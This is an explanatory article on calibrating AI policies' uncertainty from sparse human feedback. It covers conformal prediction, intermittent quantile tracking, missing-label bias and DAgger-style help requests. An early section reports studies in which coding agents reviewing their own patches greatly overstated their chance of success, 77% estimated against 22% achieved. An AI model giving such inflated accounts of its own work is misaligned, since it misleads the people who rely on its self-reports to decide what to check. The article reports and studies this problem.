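# Updating an AI policy's uncertainty from occasional human feedback

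## What it means to calibrate a policy before and during deployment

A policy is a learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. A robot arm's policy turns camera images into movements. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs programs with little supervision, and its policy turns a request and the current code into the next command. Many policies also estimate how likely they are to be right, and engineers use that estimate to decide when the system acts alone and when it stops to involve a person. Calibrating a policy means making that estimate accurate.

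Engineers can calibrate a policy before release, using a fixed set of cases with known answers, and continue after release, using the corrections people give while the system works. A step's *label* is the correct answer or action for that step, whether a person supplies it or a later outcome reveals it. After release, labels are scarce, and people often supply them because something has gone wrong. The labelled steps are therefore a biased sample of everything the policy did, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

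### Two meanings of "calibrated"

A policy's confidence can come from the probabilities it assigns to its own actions. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. Many of these policies choose each component of a movement from a fixed set of options and give every option a probability. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen options, so a policy that picks four components with probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55 has a confidence of 0.80. They treat this average as the chance that the whole task will succeed and test whether it is accurate. It may not be, because training ties the probabilities to imitating the next movement in a demonstration. As *CalVLA* (2026) points out, a robot can keep issuing confident actions after its gripper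 has missed the object.

An engineer can ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 software repair tasks with three models then at the frontier. After each attempt, a second agent built on the same model reviewed the patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77% and the actual success rate was 22%. The corresponding figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

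These models fail the more familiar test of calibration, which compares stated probabilities with frequencies. If C is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a calibrated policy satisfies P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value c. For example, it succeeds on 80% of the trials on which it reports 80% confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups trials into bands by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and success rate across the bands. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts, split into two bands of 50. In the higher-confidence band, it reports 0.90 on average and succeeds 35 times, a gap of 0.20. In the other, it reports 0.60 on average and succeeds 28 times, a gap of 0.04. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.12.

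An agent can have a low ECE even if its confidence estimates don't distinguish successes from failures. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, observe that a constant estimate can be perfectly calibrated. An agent that succeeds on 22% of tasks and reports 22% every time has an ECE of zero, but its reports can't help a person choose which tasks to check. Something close to this happened in the data of Kaddour and colleagues. A simple rescaling of the estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, and that order separated successes from failures only slightly better than chance. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same overconfidence with three other ways of prompting for confidence, though it reported that the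 scores were useful for ranking. How well such scores rank successes above failures probably depends on the task.

The other meaning of "calibrated" concerns *prediction sets*. The policy's output comes with a set of answers or actions, which should contain the label at a rate the engineer has chosen in advance. If the target miscoverage rate is α = 0.1, at most one set in ten should miss the label. Larger sets indicate more uncertainty, so a robot whose set of plausible next positions covers half the table is less certain than one whose set fits inside a coin.

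### Split conformal prediction by hand

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building such sets around any model, however inaccurate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which needs only a modest number of labelled cases not used in training.

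For example, to calibrate the policy of a robot arm that carries a cup, engineers freeze the policy, collect 99 new moments, and have a person mark where the gripper should go next in each.

1. For each moment, compute a *nonconformity score*, a number for how far the policy's output lies from the label. Here it can be the distance in centimetres between the policy's proposed position and the person's.
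2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1 this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the *threshold* q is the 90th smallest score. Say it is 2.4 cm.
4. At every new moment, the prediction set is every position whose score is at most q, which means every position within 2.4 cm of the one the policy proposes.

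The proof ranks the new moment's unseen score together with the 99 old ones. If the new moment is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. The set contains the label exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% chance. Ties can only raise this chance. Rounding can also raise it slightly, but without ties it never exceeds 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 91% here. The "+ 1" in the formula also sets a minimum sample size. With only eight scores, the required rank is nine, which does not exist, so only the set of all positions keeps the guarantee.

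The argument holds whether or not the policy is good. But Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the usefulness of the sets depends on the quality of the score. If the scores are random noise, the sets still cover at the right rate, but only by being large and arbitrary.

The 90% is also an average over both new cases and possible calibration samples. A policy could cover 98% of easy moments and 58% of hard ones and still reach 90% if four moments in five are easy. A different sample of 99 moments would also have given a different q, and true coverage varies around 90% from one sample to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. An engineer deploys only one threshold, and its coverage may be below 90%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier method for selecting safe policies, whose guarantee holds in expectation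 but can fail for a particular deployment when the variance is high.

### Exchangeability, and how deployment breaks it

The key step in the proof was "equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks". It assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the cases, old and new together, is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent, since each card dealt changes what is left. Exchangeability rules out any systematic difference between early and late cases.

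Such differences can arise during deployment when the robot moves to a new kitchen, with objects and camera angles that the calibration sample lacked, or when the user of the same kitchen changes their mind about where the cup belongs. Suppose the new preference adds 1.5 cm to every score. The 2.4 cm threshold now covers only the moments whose old score was 0.9 cm or less. If those made up 35% of the sample, coverage has dropped from 90% to 35% without any change in the policy or the camera images.

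Retraining also breaks exchangeability, because the 99 scores measured the old policy's errors and the new policy makes different ones. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) considers a planner operating among others who react to it. Each update also changes how they behave, so exchangeability fails at every update. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) describes the same loop outside robotics. A lending rule affects who gets credit, which changes the default records the lender later uses to retrain the rule.

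Engineers can repair a calibration offline if they can describe the change in advance. If they can prove that an update moves no score by more than 0.5 cm, they can raise the threshold from 2.4 to 2.9 cm and keep the guarantee. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* derives such a bound from the size of the policy change. If only the mix of situations has changed, and the engineers know how, weighted conformal prediction can reweight the calibration cases to match the new mix. When a user changes their mind, the engineers have neither a bound nor known weights.

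Labels from the deployment itself can expose such a break. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a running bet against exchangeability. For each new label, r is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one. The method multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by 2(1 − r). As long as the cases are exchangeable, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the user's preferences have changed and r is 0.05 for each new label, the total grows by a factor of 1.9 per label and passes 20 on the fifth. But the test is reliable only if the labeled cases are representative. If people label only the failures, the scores will look large and the total will pass 20 even though nothing has changed.

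### Why agreement between models can mislead

Two older methods estimate uncertainty without any labels after deployment. For an *ensemble*, engineers train several copies of the policy separately on the same demonstrations and treat disagreement among the copies' proposed actions as uncertainty. *Monte Carlo dropout* gets similar disagreement from a single network by running it several times with different random parts switched off each time.

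Both methods measure how tightly the training data constrain the output for a given input. The copies usually disagree on an unfamiliar input, but not on a familiar one whose right answer has changed. For example, if the cup went on the left shelf in every demonstration and the user now wants it on the right, the images look the same as before and every copy still chooses the left shelf. Statisticians call a change in the inputs *covariate shift* and a change in the right answer for the same input *concept shift*.

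In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), an ensemble of models predicted where a robot's actions would lead. Their predictions disagreed most when the lighting changed, which is a pure covariate shift. Disagreement did not rise, and sometimes fell, when the floor was slippery, the robot was shoved or its arm was sluggish, although each of these makes the same action lead somewhere new.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, found the same problem when the person's preference changed. Their simulated robot learned to carry a cup to one goal, and midway through deployment the simulated expert began to prefer another. They built an interval from three times the standard deviation of a three-member ensemble. When the preference changed, the miscoverage rate, which is the share of steps on which the expert's action fell outside the interval, rose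 to 1.0. When they instead changed the robot's starting position but not the goal, the ensemble did about as well as a method that learned from feedback. Disagreement among the ensemble members is therefore still a reasonable warning of strange inputs, but it cannot reflect a new preference until someone retrains the members on labels that express it.

### Offline and online calibration compared

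Online calibration adjusts the threshold each time one of those labels arrives during deployment, raising it after a miss and lowering it after a hit.

| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses which cases get labels | The engineers, ideally by drawing them at random | The user, the system or both, as the work goes along |
| Whether the data stand still | They must: calibration cases and later cases have to be exchangeable | They need not: the sequence of cases can be arbitrary |
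| What an unlabelled case means | Nothing; it never enters the calculation | A step on which the set hit or missed and nobody recorded which |
| What the guarantee is | A probability, over random draws of the calibration sample and the new case | A long-run frequency, over the steps of the one sequence that occurred |

The offline and online guarantees are easy to confuse because both may appear as "90%". The offline guarantee applies to the next case, provided the assumption holds. Under the online guarantee, the miscoverage rate e over T steps approaches α as T grows. This holds for any sequence of events, even a hostile one, but guarantees nothing about any particular case. A run of 900 hits followed by 100 straight misses has a miscoverage rate of exactly 0.1, which is little help if those misses all happen while the robot is handling glass. Zhao and colleagues concede a related limitation,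 that their own guarantee is asymptotic while robots work for finite periods.

The guarantees can hold together when the data distribution doesn't change. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the cases are exchangeable, each new label is added to the calibration sample, and no scores are tied, then misses on different steps are independent and long-run coverage converges to 1 − α. This result is no longer assured if the engineers keep the original 99 scores and never add to them, because one unlucky threshold then affects every later step.

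Unlabelled cases cause the most trouble. If a deployed policy takes a thousand steps and receives forty labels, it also hits or misses on each of the other 960, and the online guarantee applies to all thousand steps. When the user gives no feedback on a step, it may mean that they approved, were looking elsewhere, or thought the mistake was too small to mention.

### Volunteered and requested feedback

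A person can volunteer a label, or the system can request one. Roboticists call these *human-gated* and *robot-gated* feedback, but *volunteered* and *requested* are plainer and also cover systems that are not robots.

The user study in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) shows how different volunteered and requested feedback are for the person giving it. In the volunteered condition, participants watched several robots continuously and took over whenever they thought it would lead to more successes. In the requested condition, they played Concentration, a card-matching memory game, and switched to a robot only when it called for help. The researchers scored the requested condition on both completed tasks and matched pairs of cards, since the point of requested feedback is to free the person for something else. But someone absorbed in a card game volunteers nothing, so a robot that fails without asking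 for help produces no label for calibration.

Coding agents can receive feedback in the same session both when users interrupt them and when they stop to ask for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted it on about 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so on about 9%. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it.

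Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than mistakes. In the company's own classification, which Claude carried out, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 5% changed the requirements partway through the task. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 14% because the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. A calibration method that treats every interruption as a sign of a mistake would misread many in these last two groups.

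A system can also request feedback instead of acting. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, consider a system that at each step either answers or passes the case to someone more capable, and receives the correct label only when it passes the case on. One example is a lightweight safety monitor for a language model that escalates some inputs to a human and gets no feedback on its verdicts for the rest.

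### Why a label is missing

Whether the labelled steps represent the unlabelled ones depends on why some labels are missing. The *observation probability*, p, is the chance that a given step receives a label. Statisticians usually distinguish three kinds of missing data by what p depends on.

Labels are *missing completely at random* when p does not depend on the step. For example, a system that requests a label with a fixed 10% chance at every step produces labels of this kind, and the miscoverage rate among them is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. The whiteboard-wiping experiment of Zhao and colleagues partly worked this way. To get spontaneous human intervention at a steady rate, their interface prompted the person at random with a 20% chance. This kept the experiment controlled, but real users would intervene less regularly.

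Labels are *missing at random* when p, the probability that a step is labelled, depends only on things the system has recorded. Suppose a user checks 30% of an agent's steps by day and 5% by night, and the log records the time of each step. Each half of the day has 1,000 steps, and the sets miss on 10% of day steps and 20% of night steps, so the true miscoverage rate is 15%. The user labels 300 day steps with 30 misses and 50 night steps with 10 misses, which gives a raw rate of 40 in 350, or 11.4%. Labelled steps resemble unlabelled steps from the same half of the day, so engineers can correct the rate by counting each label 1/p times. This is called *inverse-probability weighting*. The 30 day misses then count as 100 and the 10 night misses as 200, which gives 300 misses in 2,000 steps, or 15%.

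Labels are *missing not at random* when p depends on the unseen label or error itself, even after accounting for everything in the log. For example, a user skimming an agent's edit corrects a bug they notice but would have given no feedback if the edit had been fine. Two steps can therefore match in every logged detail, including the request, the confidence and the hour, yet only the one with the bug gets a label. Weighting by the log alone can't correct this bias. The policy looks worse than it is when users report mistakes, and better when they only click approval on good results.

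Whether labels are missing at random or missing not at random depends on what the engineers chose to log. If the record above left out the time of day, the same user's labels would be missing not at random. The log alone can't be used to tell which case applies, because that would require the labels nobody gave. When the system requests feedback, its reasons for asking are on record, so the labels are missing at random as long as people answer every request. Volunteered feedback offers no such assurance, because people often give it in response to the error itself.

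## Updating the uncertainty threshold when only some labels arrive

When every step gets a label, a one-line rule can adjust a policy's threshold based on its errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed this rule in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Most later methods build on it, including those for occasional labels.

### Full feedback

*Adaptive conformal inference* keeps the split conformal recipe but varies the miscoverage rate it asks for. Let err be 1 when the set misses the label and 0 when it contains it. Let a be the rate that the method currently asks for, which starts at α. After each step, the update is

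a ← a + γ(α − err),

where γ is a step size that the engineer picks. The next threshold is the value that a share 1 − a of recent scores don't exceed. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers a by 0.045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises a by 0.005.

Gibbs and Candès tested this on the daily volatility of twelve stocks, with γ = 0.005 and a forecasting model refitted each day to the last 1,250 trading days. On four of the stocks, coverage was at times far from 90% for a version that held a at 0.1. That version failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. On the same four stocks, the adaptive version's coverage over two-year periods varied no more than it would by chance if each day had an independent 10% risk of a miss.

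The rate a can fall below zero, though. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take it from 0.1 to −0.035. No finite threshold corresponds to a negative miscoverage rate, so the set becomes every possible answer, which is useless to a robot choosing where to move. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, avoid this with *quantile tracking*, which moves the threshold itself:

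q ← q + γ(err − α).

Here γ has the same units as the score. For the robot arm that carries a cup, with q at 2.4 cm and γ at 0.05 cm, a miss raises the threshold to 2.445 cm and a hit lowers it to 2.395 cm. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the threshold does not change on average when one step in ten misses.

The rule is gradient descent on the *quantile loss*. For a threshold q and a score s, this loss is (1 − α)(s − q) if the score is above the threshold and α(q − s) if it isn't. With α = 0.1, raising q slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per centimetre for each score above the threshold and increases it by 0.1 per centimetre for each score below. These changes cancel out when a tenth of the scores are above the threshold, so the total loss is lowest at the threshold that misses 10% of the time. Gradient descent with step size γ moves q against the slope of the loss for the latest score, so q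 goes up by 0.9γ after a miss and down by 0.1γ after a hit.

The guarantee needs only two facts. The updates add up, so after T steps the total change in q equals γ times the difference between the number of misses and αT. And q can't go far. If no score is below 0 or above B, a threshold at or above B always produces a hit and comes down, and a threshold below 0 always produces a miss and goes up. A threshold that starts between 0 and B therefore never moves more than B + γ from its starting point. Dividing by γT gives

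|miscoverage rate − α| ≤ (B + γ) / (γT).

With B = 1, γ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the limit is 0.021, so the miscoverage rate must end between 7.9% and 12.1% for every sequence of scores.

A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the sets erratic. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that with a constant step size the threshold never settles, even when the scores come independently from one fixed distribution. The chance of covering the next label keeps returning to values near 0 and near 1, and only the average is right. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, such as t^(−0.6) at step t, the threshold converges to the correct value, but small steps make it slow to react when a user's preferences change. The paper's bound also allows the step size to grow again after a suspected change, as long as this doesn't happen too often.

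### Intermittent quantile tracking

Neither rule applies directly when a step has no label, because err is then unknown. Zhao and colleagues, whose experiments with changing preferences appeared earlier, built *intermittent quantile tracking* for this case, for use in robots that also decide when to ask for help. Let obs be 1 if a label arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the observation probability at that step. The update is

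q ← q + (γ/p)(err − α) · obs.

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 cm and p = 0.2, the factor γ/p is 0.25 cm. An observed miss adds 0.225 cm to the threshold, an observed hit subtracts 0.025 cm, and an unlabelled step changes nothing. Six steps from a starting threshold of 2.4 cm might go as follows.

| Step | Score (cm) | Label arrives | Outcome | Change (cm) | Threshold afterwards (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
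| 1 | 1.7 | no | hit, unrecorded | 0 | 2.400 |
| 2 | 3.1 | yes | miss | +0.225 | 2.625 |
| 3 | 2.9 | no | miss, unrecorded | 0 | 2.625 |
| 4 | 2.0 | no | hit, unrecorded | 0 | 2.625 |
| 5 | 1.2 | yes | hit | −0.025 | 2.600 |
| 6 | 0.8 | no | hit, unrecorded | 0 | 2.600 |

The unobserved miss at step 3 doesn't change the threshold, but each observed miss counts five times to make up for unobserved ones. A miss has a 20% chance of adding 0.225 cm, for an average of 0.045 cm, the same as with full feedback. A hit has a 20% chance of subtracting 0.025 cm, for an average of −0.005 cm, which also matches full feedback. Survey statisticians call this weighting the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, as *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) points out.

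Zhao and colleagues also give an intermittent version of adaptive conformal inference, which needs the weights in two places. It divides each update of a by p, and it counts each recorded score 1/p times when turning a into a threshold.

Other methods change the threshold even on unlabelled steps. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) predict an upper limit on how many interactions an AI agent will need to finish a task. When a user stops the agent early, nobody learns whether the limit was right unless the organisation pays to continue the run in a sandbox, which it does for randomly selected tasks. The simplest version of their method replaces err with err/p when the outcome is known and with 0 when it isn't. Applied to the robot's threshold, this would add 0.245 cm after an observed miss and subtract 0.005 cm on every other step, labelled or not. The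 averages are again correct, but the sets shrink throughout any long gap between labels. In their software engineering test, this version was valid but too cautious. Its limits were loose, and coverage was well above the 90% target.

Their improved method, PROBE, uses a guess ρ at the chance of a miss. It replaces err with ρ on an unlabelled step and with ρ + (err − ρ)/p on a labelled one. The average is still err, however bad the guess, but a good guess makes the updates less noisy. Setting ρ to the target miss rate α gives the same update signal as intermittent quantile tracking, so leaving the threshold alone on unlabelled steps amounts to guessing that the chance of a miss on those steps is exactly α.

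### When the weight matters

If p is the same at every step, γ/p is a constant, so inverse-probability weighting has the same effect as choosing a larger γ.

The stock-price tests of Zhao and colleagues show this. They forecast Amazon's share price with a simple autoregressive model, which predicts each price from the previous three, and revealed the true price on a random 10% of steps. They aimed for 90% coverage. Following a rule of thumb from quantile tracking, they set the step size to a multiplier times the largest recent score, and tested the method with and without dividing that step size by p. The widths below are in the units of the share price, and all figures are averages over five runs.

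| Multiplier | Coverage, undivided step | Width, undivided step | Coverage, step divided by p | Width, step divided by p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 47.5 | 93.7% | 425.4 |
| 0.1 | 87.6% | 16.9 | 90.3% | 47.5 |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 9.4 | 87.6% | 16.9 |

Dividing by 0.1 is the same as multiplying by 10, so the divided step with a multiplier of 0.1 gives the same results as the undivided step with a multiplier of 1.0. The next row shows the same pattern. These tests are therefore informative about step size, but they can't show whether the weight corrects for uneven feedback, because the feedback was even.

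When labels are scarce, intervals must be much wider to reach about 90% coverage. Going from 87.6% to 90.3% coverage almost triples their average width. When Zhao and colleagues revealed 90% of prices, intervals with a width of about 18 covered 89.4%. Very small updates gave even worse results. With a Transformer as the forecaster and a multiplier of 0.01, the undivided version covered only 36% of prices, and its longest run of consecutive misses averaged 213 time steps.

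The weight changes the result when the miss rate varies with p. Suppose a coding agent takes half its steps in familiar code and half in unfamiliar code. In familiar code, its sets miss on 4% of steps and the user labels half of the steps. In unfamiliar code, they miss on 16% of steps and the user labels only 5%. The true miscoverage rate is 10%, which is the target. Over 10,000 steps, the user gives 2,500 labels in familiar code, with 100 misses, and 250 in unfamiliar code, with 40 misses. The miss rate among labelled steps is therefore 140 in 2,750, or 5.1%.

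Without the weight, quantile tracking would lower the threshold because the labelled miss rate is only 5.1%, and would keep lowering it until 10% of the labelled steps were misses. If the miss rates in both contexts rose in proportion, the true rate would then be about 19.6%, nearly double the target, though the agent would look well calibrated in the log. With the weight, the 100 misses count as 200 and the 40 count as 800, which gives 1,000 misses in 10,000 steps. That is the 10% target, so the threshold stays where it is.

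Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, found a similar problem in simulations of a system that chooses among several actions and sees only the outcome of the one it takes. They wanted each action's prediction sets to cover the outcomes that would have occurred if the system had taken that action at every step. Under ordinary adaptive conformal inference, coverage of the recorded outcomes stayed almost exactly on target even as coverage for the actions not taken got worse. In one setting, where the probability of taking an action could be as low as 0.1%, sets meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered only about 42% for the action with the lowest coverage. Dividing each error by the probability of taking the action greatly reduced such gaps in the simulated tasks, though the gains varied across other benchmarks.

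Weighting makes the threshold less steady. In the coding example, with γ = 0.05, an observed miss raises the threshold by 0.09 in familiar code and by 0.9 in unfamiliar code.

### The coverage bound and its assumption

The bound for intermittent feedback follows the same two steps as the bound for full feedback, with an average added. Suppose γ is fixed, scores lie between 0 and B, and p never falls below a positive minimum, p_min. The factor in each update is now at most γ/p_min, so the threshold never moves more than B + γ/p_min from its starting point.

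Next, consider the average change in q at one step, given the input and everything that has happened so far. A label arrives with probability p, and the update divides by p. If the arrival of the label is independent of whether the set missed, the two cancel and the average change is γ times the chance of a miss minus α. Adding these changes over T steps, averaging over which labels arrive, and dividing by γT gives

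|average miscoverage rate − α| ≤ (B + γ/p_min) / (γT) = B/(γT) + 1/(p_min T).

The argument depends on the independence assumption, which holds when labels are missing at random. It also requires the system to know p. If labels are not missing at random, the two factors no longer cancel, and the threshold settles at the wrong rate however long the deployment lasts.

If γ changes over time, the bound replaces the factor 1/γ with the initial value of 1/γ plus the sizes of all its later changes. This explains why the unweighted rule, which is equivalent to the weighted rule with a step of γp, fails when p varies. In the coding example, the reciprocal of that step jumps between 2/γ and 20/γ whenever the agent moves between familiar and unfamiliar code. If the contexts alternate at random, the sum of these jumps grows in proportion to T, so the bound never shrinks.

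### Why the bound holds only on average

Zhao and colleagues state the bound more strongly, as a limit on the miscoverage rate of every run, but this can't be right. With B = 1, γ = p = 0.1, T = 100 and α = 0.1, the bound is 0.2, so no run should have a miscoverage rate above 30%. But with probability 0.9^100, about one in 38,000, no label arrives. The threshold then stays where it started, and if every score is above it, the miscoverage rate is 100%.

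Less extreme failures are much more common. Suppose that every score is 0.8 and the threshold starts at 0.5. Every step is a miss until the first label arrives and raises the threshold to 1.4. If no label arrives in the first 30 steps, the run has at least 31 misses and exceeds the supposed limit. This happens with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%.

The proof fixes the whole sequence of hits and misses and then averages over which labels arrive, as though each still arrived with probability p. This is an error because the hits and misses depend on which labels arrived. In the example, if step 1 missed and step 2 hit, the label at step 1 must have arrived, because nothing else could have raised the threshold. Given that sequence, the label arrived with probability 1, not 0.1. The proof for their intermittent version of adaptive conformal inference has the same flaw.

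Later papers avoid this problem by averaging over runs without fixing the errors first. Hou and colleagues prove that for scores between 0 and 1, the average coverage is within (1/γ + 1/p_min)/T of the target. In their application, a small local processor quickly approximates the solutions to systems of linear equations and gives a set meant to contain the exact solution. After answering, it sometimes sends the problem to a cloud server, which returns the exact solution. A random draw with known probability p decides whether to send each problem, and p rises with the size of the set, so the system uses the server more often when it is less certain. Over 5,000 problems, with γ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, this method kept coverage at the target with sets similar in size to those from constant feedback, and used the cloud about 40% less.

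### Adding prior knowledge with a mirror step

Engineers often have some idea of how large the scores will be, which could save many steps of trial and error when labels are scarce. In *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) use this knowledge to decide how far each label should move the threshold. They aim for a guarantee that holds for every sequence, but the guarantee they prove holds on average over which labels arrive, because their proof requires that averaging.

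The engineer first writes down a prior, a probability distribution over scores. Let F(q) be the share of scores that the prior places at or below q. The method converts the threshold to a second scale,

z = F(q) + σq,

where σ is a small positive number. It makes the usual update on that scale, adding (γ/p)(err − α) to z if a label arrives, and then finds the threshold that corresponds to the new z. This is a form of *mirror descent*, an optimisation method that takes its steps on a transformed scale and then maps the result back. The term σq ensures that every z has exactly one threshold, even outside the range that the prior covers.

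The transformation moves the threshold less where the prior density of scores is higher. Suppose σ = 0.5 and an observed miss adds 0.225 to z. If the prior density near the current threshold is 4, z rises 4.5 times as fast as q, and the threshold moves by 0.05. If the density there is close to zero, z rises half as fast as q, and the threshold moves by 0.45. The larger move is appropriate because the threshold must travel further to change coverage when there are few scores nearby.

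A bad prior can't stop the average miscoverage rate from approaching the target, but it can slow it down. The bound of Wang and colleagues for a fixed step is

|average miscoverage rate − α| ≤ (LB + Lγ/(μ p_min)) / (γT),

where L is an upper limit on how fast z rises with q and μ is a lower limit. If both equal 1, this is the ordinary bound. For B = 1, γ = p_min = 0.1 and T = 1,000, that is 0.02. With L = 4.5 and μ = 0.5, as in the example above, it is 0.135. A sharply peaked prior therefore weakens the worst-case guarantee even though it may improve the results when it is right.

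Wang and colleagues tested the method on locating a device indoors from the strength of the radio signals it receives from 520 access points. The data came from three buildings, and they trained the location model on 1,000 samples from the first, 2,000 from the second and 8,000 from the third. They gave feedback with probability 0.5 in the first building, 0.3 in the second and 0.1 in the third, so that the building with the least training data got the most labels. The test sequence had 2,400 steps drawn equally from the three buildings, so the buildings got about 400, 240 and 80 labels. Without weights, the first building would have supplied more than half of the evidence although it accounted for a third of the steps.

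The mirror method's miscoverage rate approached the 10% target. An earlier Bayesian method, adapted to intermittent feedback, used the same prior but ended above 10%. It has no coverage guarantee, and it must store all past scores and solve an optimisation problem at every step, whereas the mirror method needs only the current threshold. The mirror method also had a lower total quantile loss than an intermittent version of adaptive conformal inference without a prior, so its thresholds were better overall as well as correct on average. This test varied p along with the quality of the model, which the stock-price tests did not do. But the researchers set p themselves and knew it exactly, which is rarely true when people volunteer feedback.

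### Small p and short deployments

Both parts of the average bound, B/(γT) and 1/(p_min T), shrink as the deployment gets longer, and the second grows as labels become rarer. Zhao and colleagues' robot algorithm resets its thresholds at the start of every episode, so T restarts from zero.

For a single run, the luck of which labels arrive matters far more than the average bound suggests. On every run, the total of the weighted observed errors is tied to the change in the threshold, so their average is close to α once T is large. The true errors, including the unrecorded ones, can still differ from that estimate. Qiao and colleagues prove that with high probability the gap between true coverage and the target is of order 1/√(p_min T), for a step size proportional to √(p_min/T). Maor Lotan and colleagues give an explicit allowance for this luck. At confidence 1 − δ, it is

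√(2 ln(1/δ) / (p_min T)) + ln(1/δ) / (3T),

which they add to a separate term for how far the threshold still has to adjust. They derived it for their own update, but intermittent quantile tracking faces the same kind of luck. The table compares the average bound for B = 1 and γ = 0.1 with this allowance at 95% confidence, for a constant p.

| Steps | p | Expected labels | Bound on the average gap | Allowance for luck in one run |
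|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.110 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.08 |

The allowance depends almost entirely on the expected number of labels. Ten labels guarantee practically nothing about a single run, whether they come from 100 steps or 1,000. Even with 1,000 labels, a threshold aimed at 10% miscoverage could have a true rate of nearly 18% without breaking the guarantee. The average bound is only 0.2 percentage points, which is far tighter than what the mathematics guarantees for a single robot. These are worst-case limits, and the deployments in the tests came much closer to their targets.

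If p varies, the formulas use its smallest value. In the coding example that is 0.05, so the 2,500 labels from familiar code do not tighten the guarantee. Very short tasks may produce no labels. A 20-step task with p = 0.1 has a 12% chance of ending without one, in which case its threshold does not change.

Changing the step size doesn't solve this. With γ = p = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, one observed miss moves the threshold by 0.9, almost the whole range. Reducing γ to 0.01 cuts the move to 0.09, but over 100 steps it raises the average bound from 0.2 to 1.1, which is too large to constrain anything. Qiao and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order 1/√(p_min T) in general, unless it uses uninformative thresholds much of the time, for example by including every answer on nine steps in ten and none on the tenth. If a deployment's number of steps is fixed, the remaining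 way to strengthen the guarantee is to raise p where it is lowest.

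## Letting the updated uncertainty decide when to ask for help

A system can raise p by asking for labels, and it can use the threshold it already tracks to decide when to ask. If recent labels have widened the interval around the policy's output, the policy's outputs have been further from what the person wants, so the system should stop and involve them. ConformalDAgger, a robot-learning algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, uses this rule and sets the interval with intermittent quantile tracking.

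### The DAgger family

The name comes from DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011 to fix a weakness of learning from demonstrations. Demonstrations cover only situations that a competent person gets into. After one small mistake, the robot is in a situation the demonstrator never faced, and further mistakes become more likely. DAgger lets the robot act, has an expert label every step with the right action, adds those labels to the training data and retrains. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that DAgger's error bounds assume the policy can achieve a low loss on the states it visits, and don't guarantee good performance from finite data.

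Labelling every step takes a lot of expert time, so DAgger's successors label only some steps. They differ mainly in what prompts a label.

| Method | What prompts a label |
|---|---|
| DAgger | Nothing in particular; the expert labels every step |
| SafeDAgger | A classifier predicts that the robot's action is too far from the expert's |
| LazyDAgger | The same kind of classifier, but the person then keeps control until the robot's proposed actions closely match theirs |
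| EnsembleDAgger | Disagreement among several trained copies of the policy, together with a classifier like SafeDAgger's |
| ThriftyDAgger | Estimates of novelty and risk, with cut-offs that keep requests within a budget |
| HG-DAgger | The person watches and takes over when they see fit |
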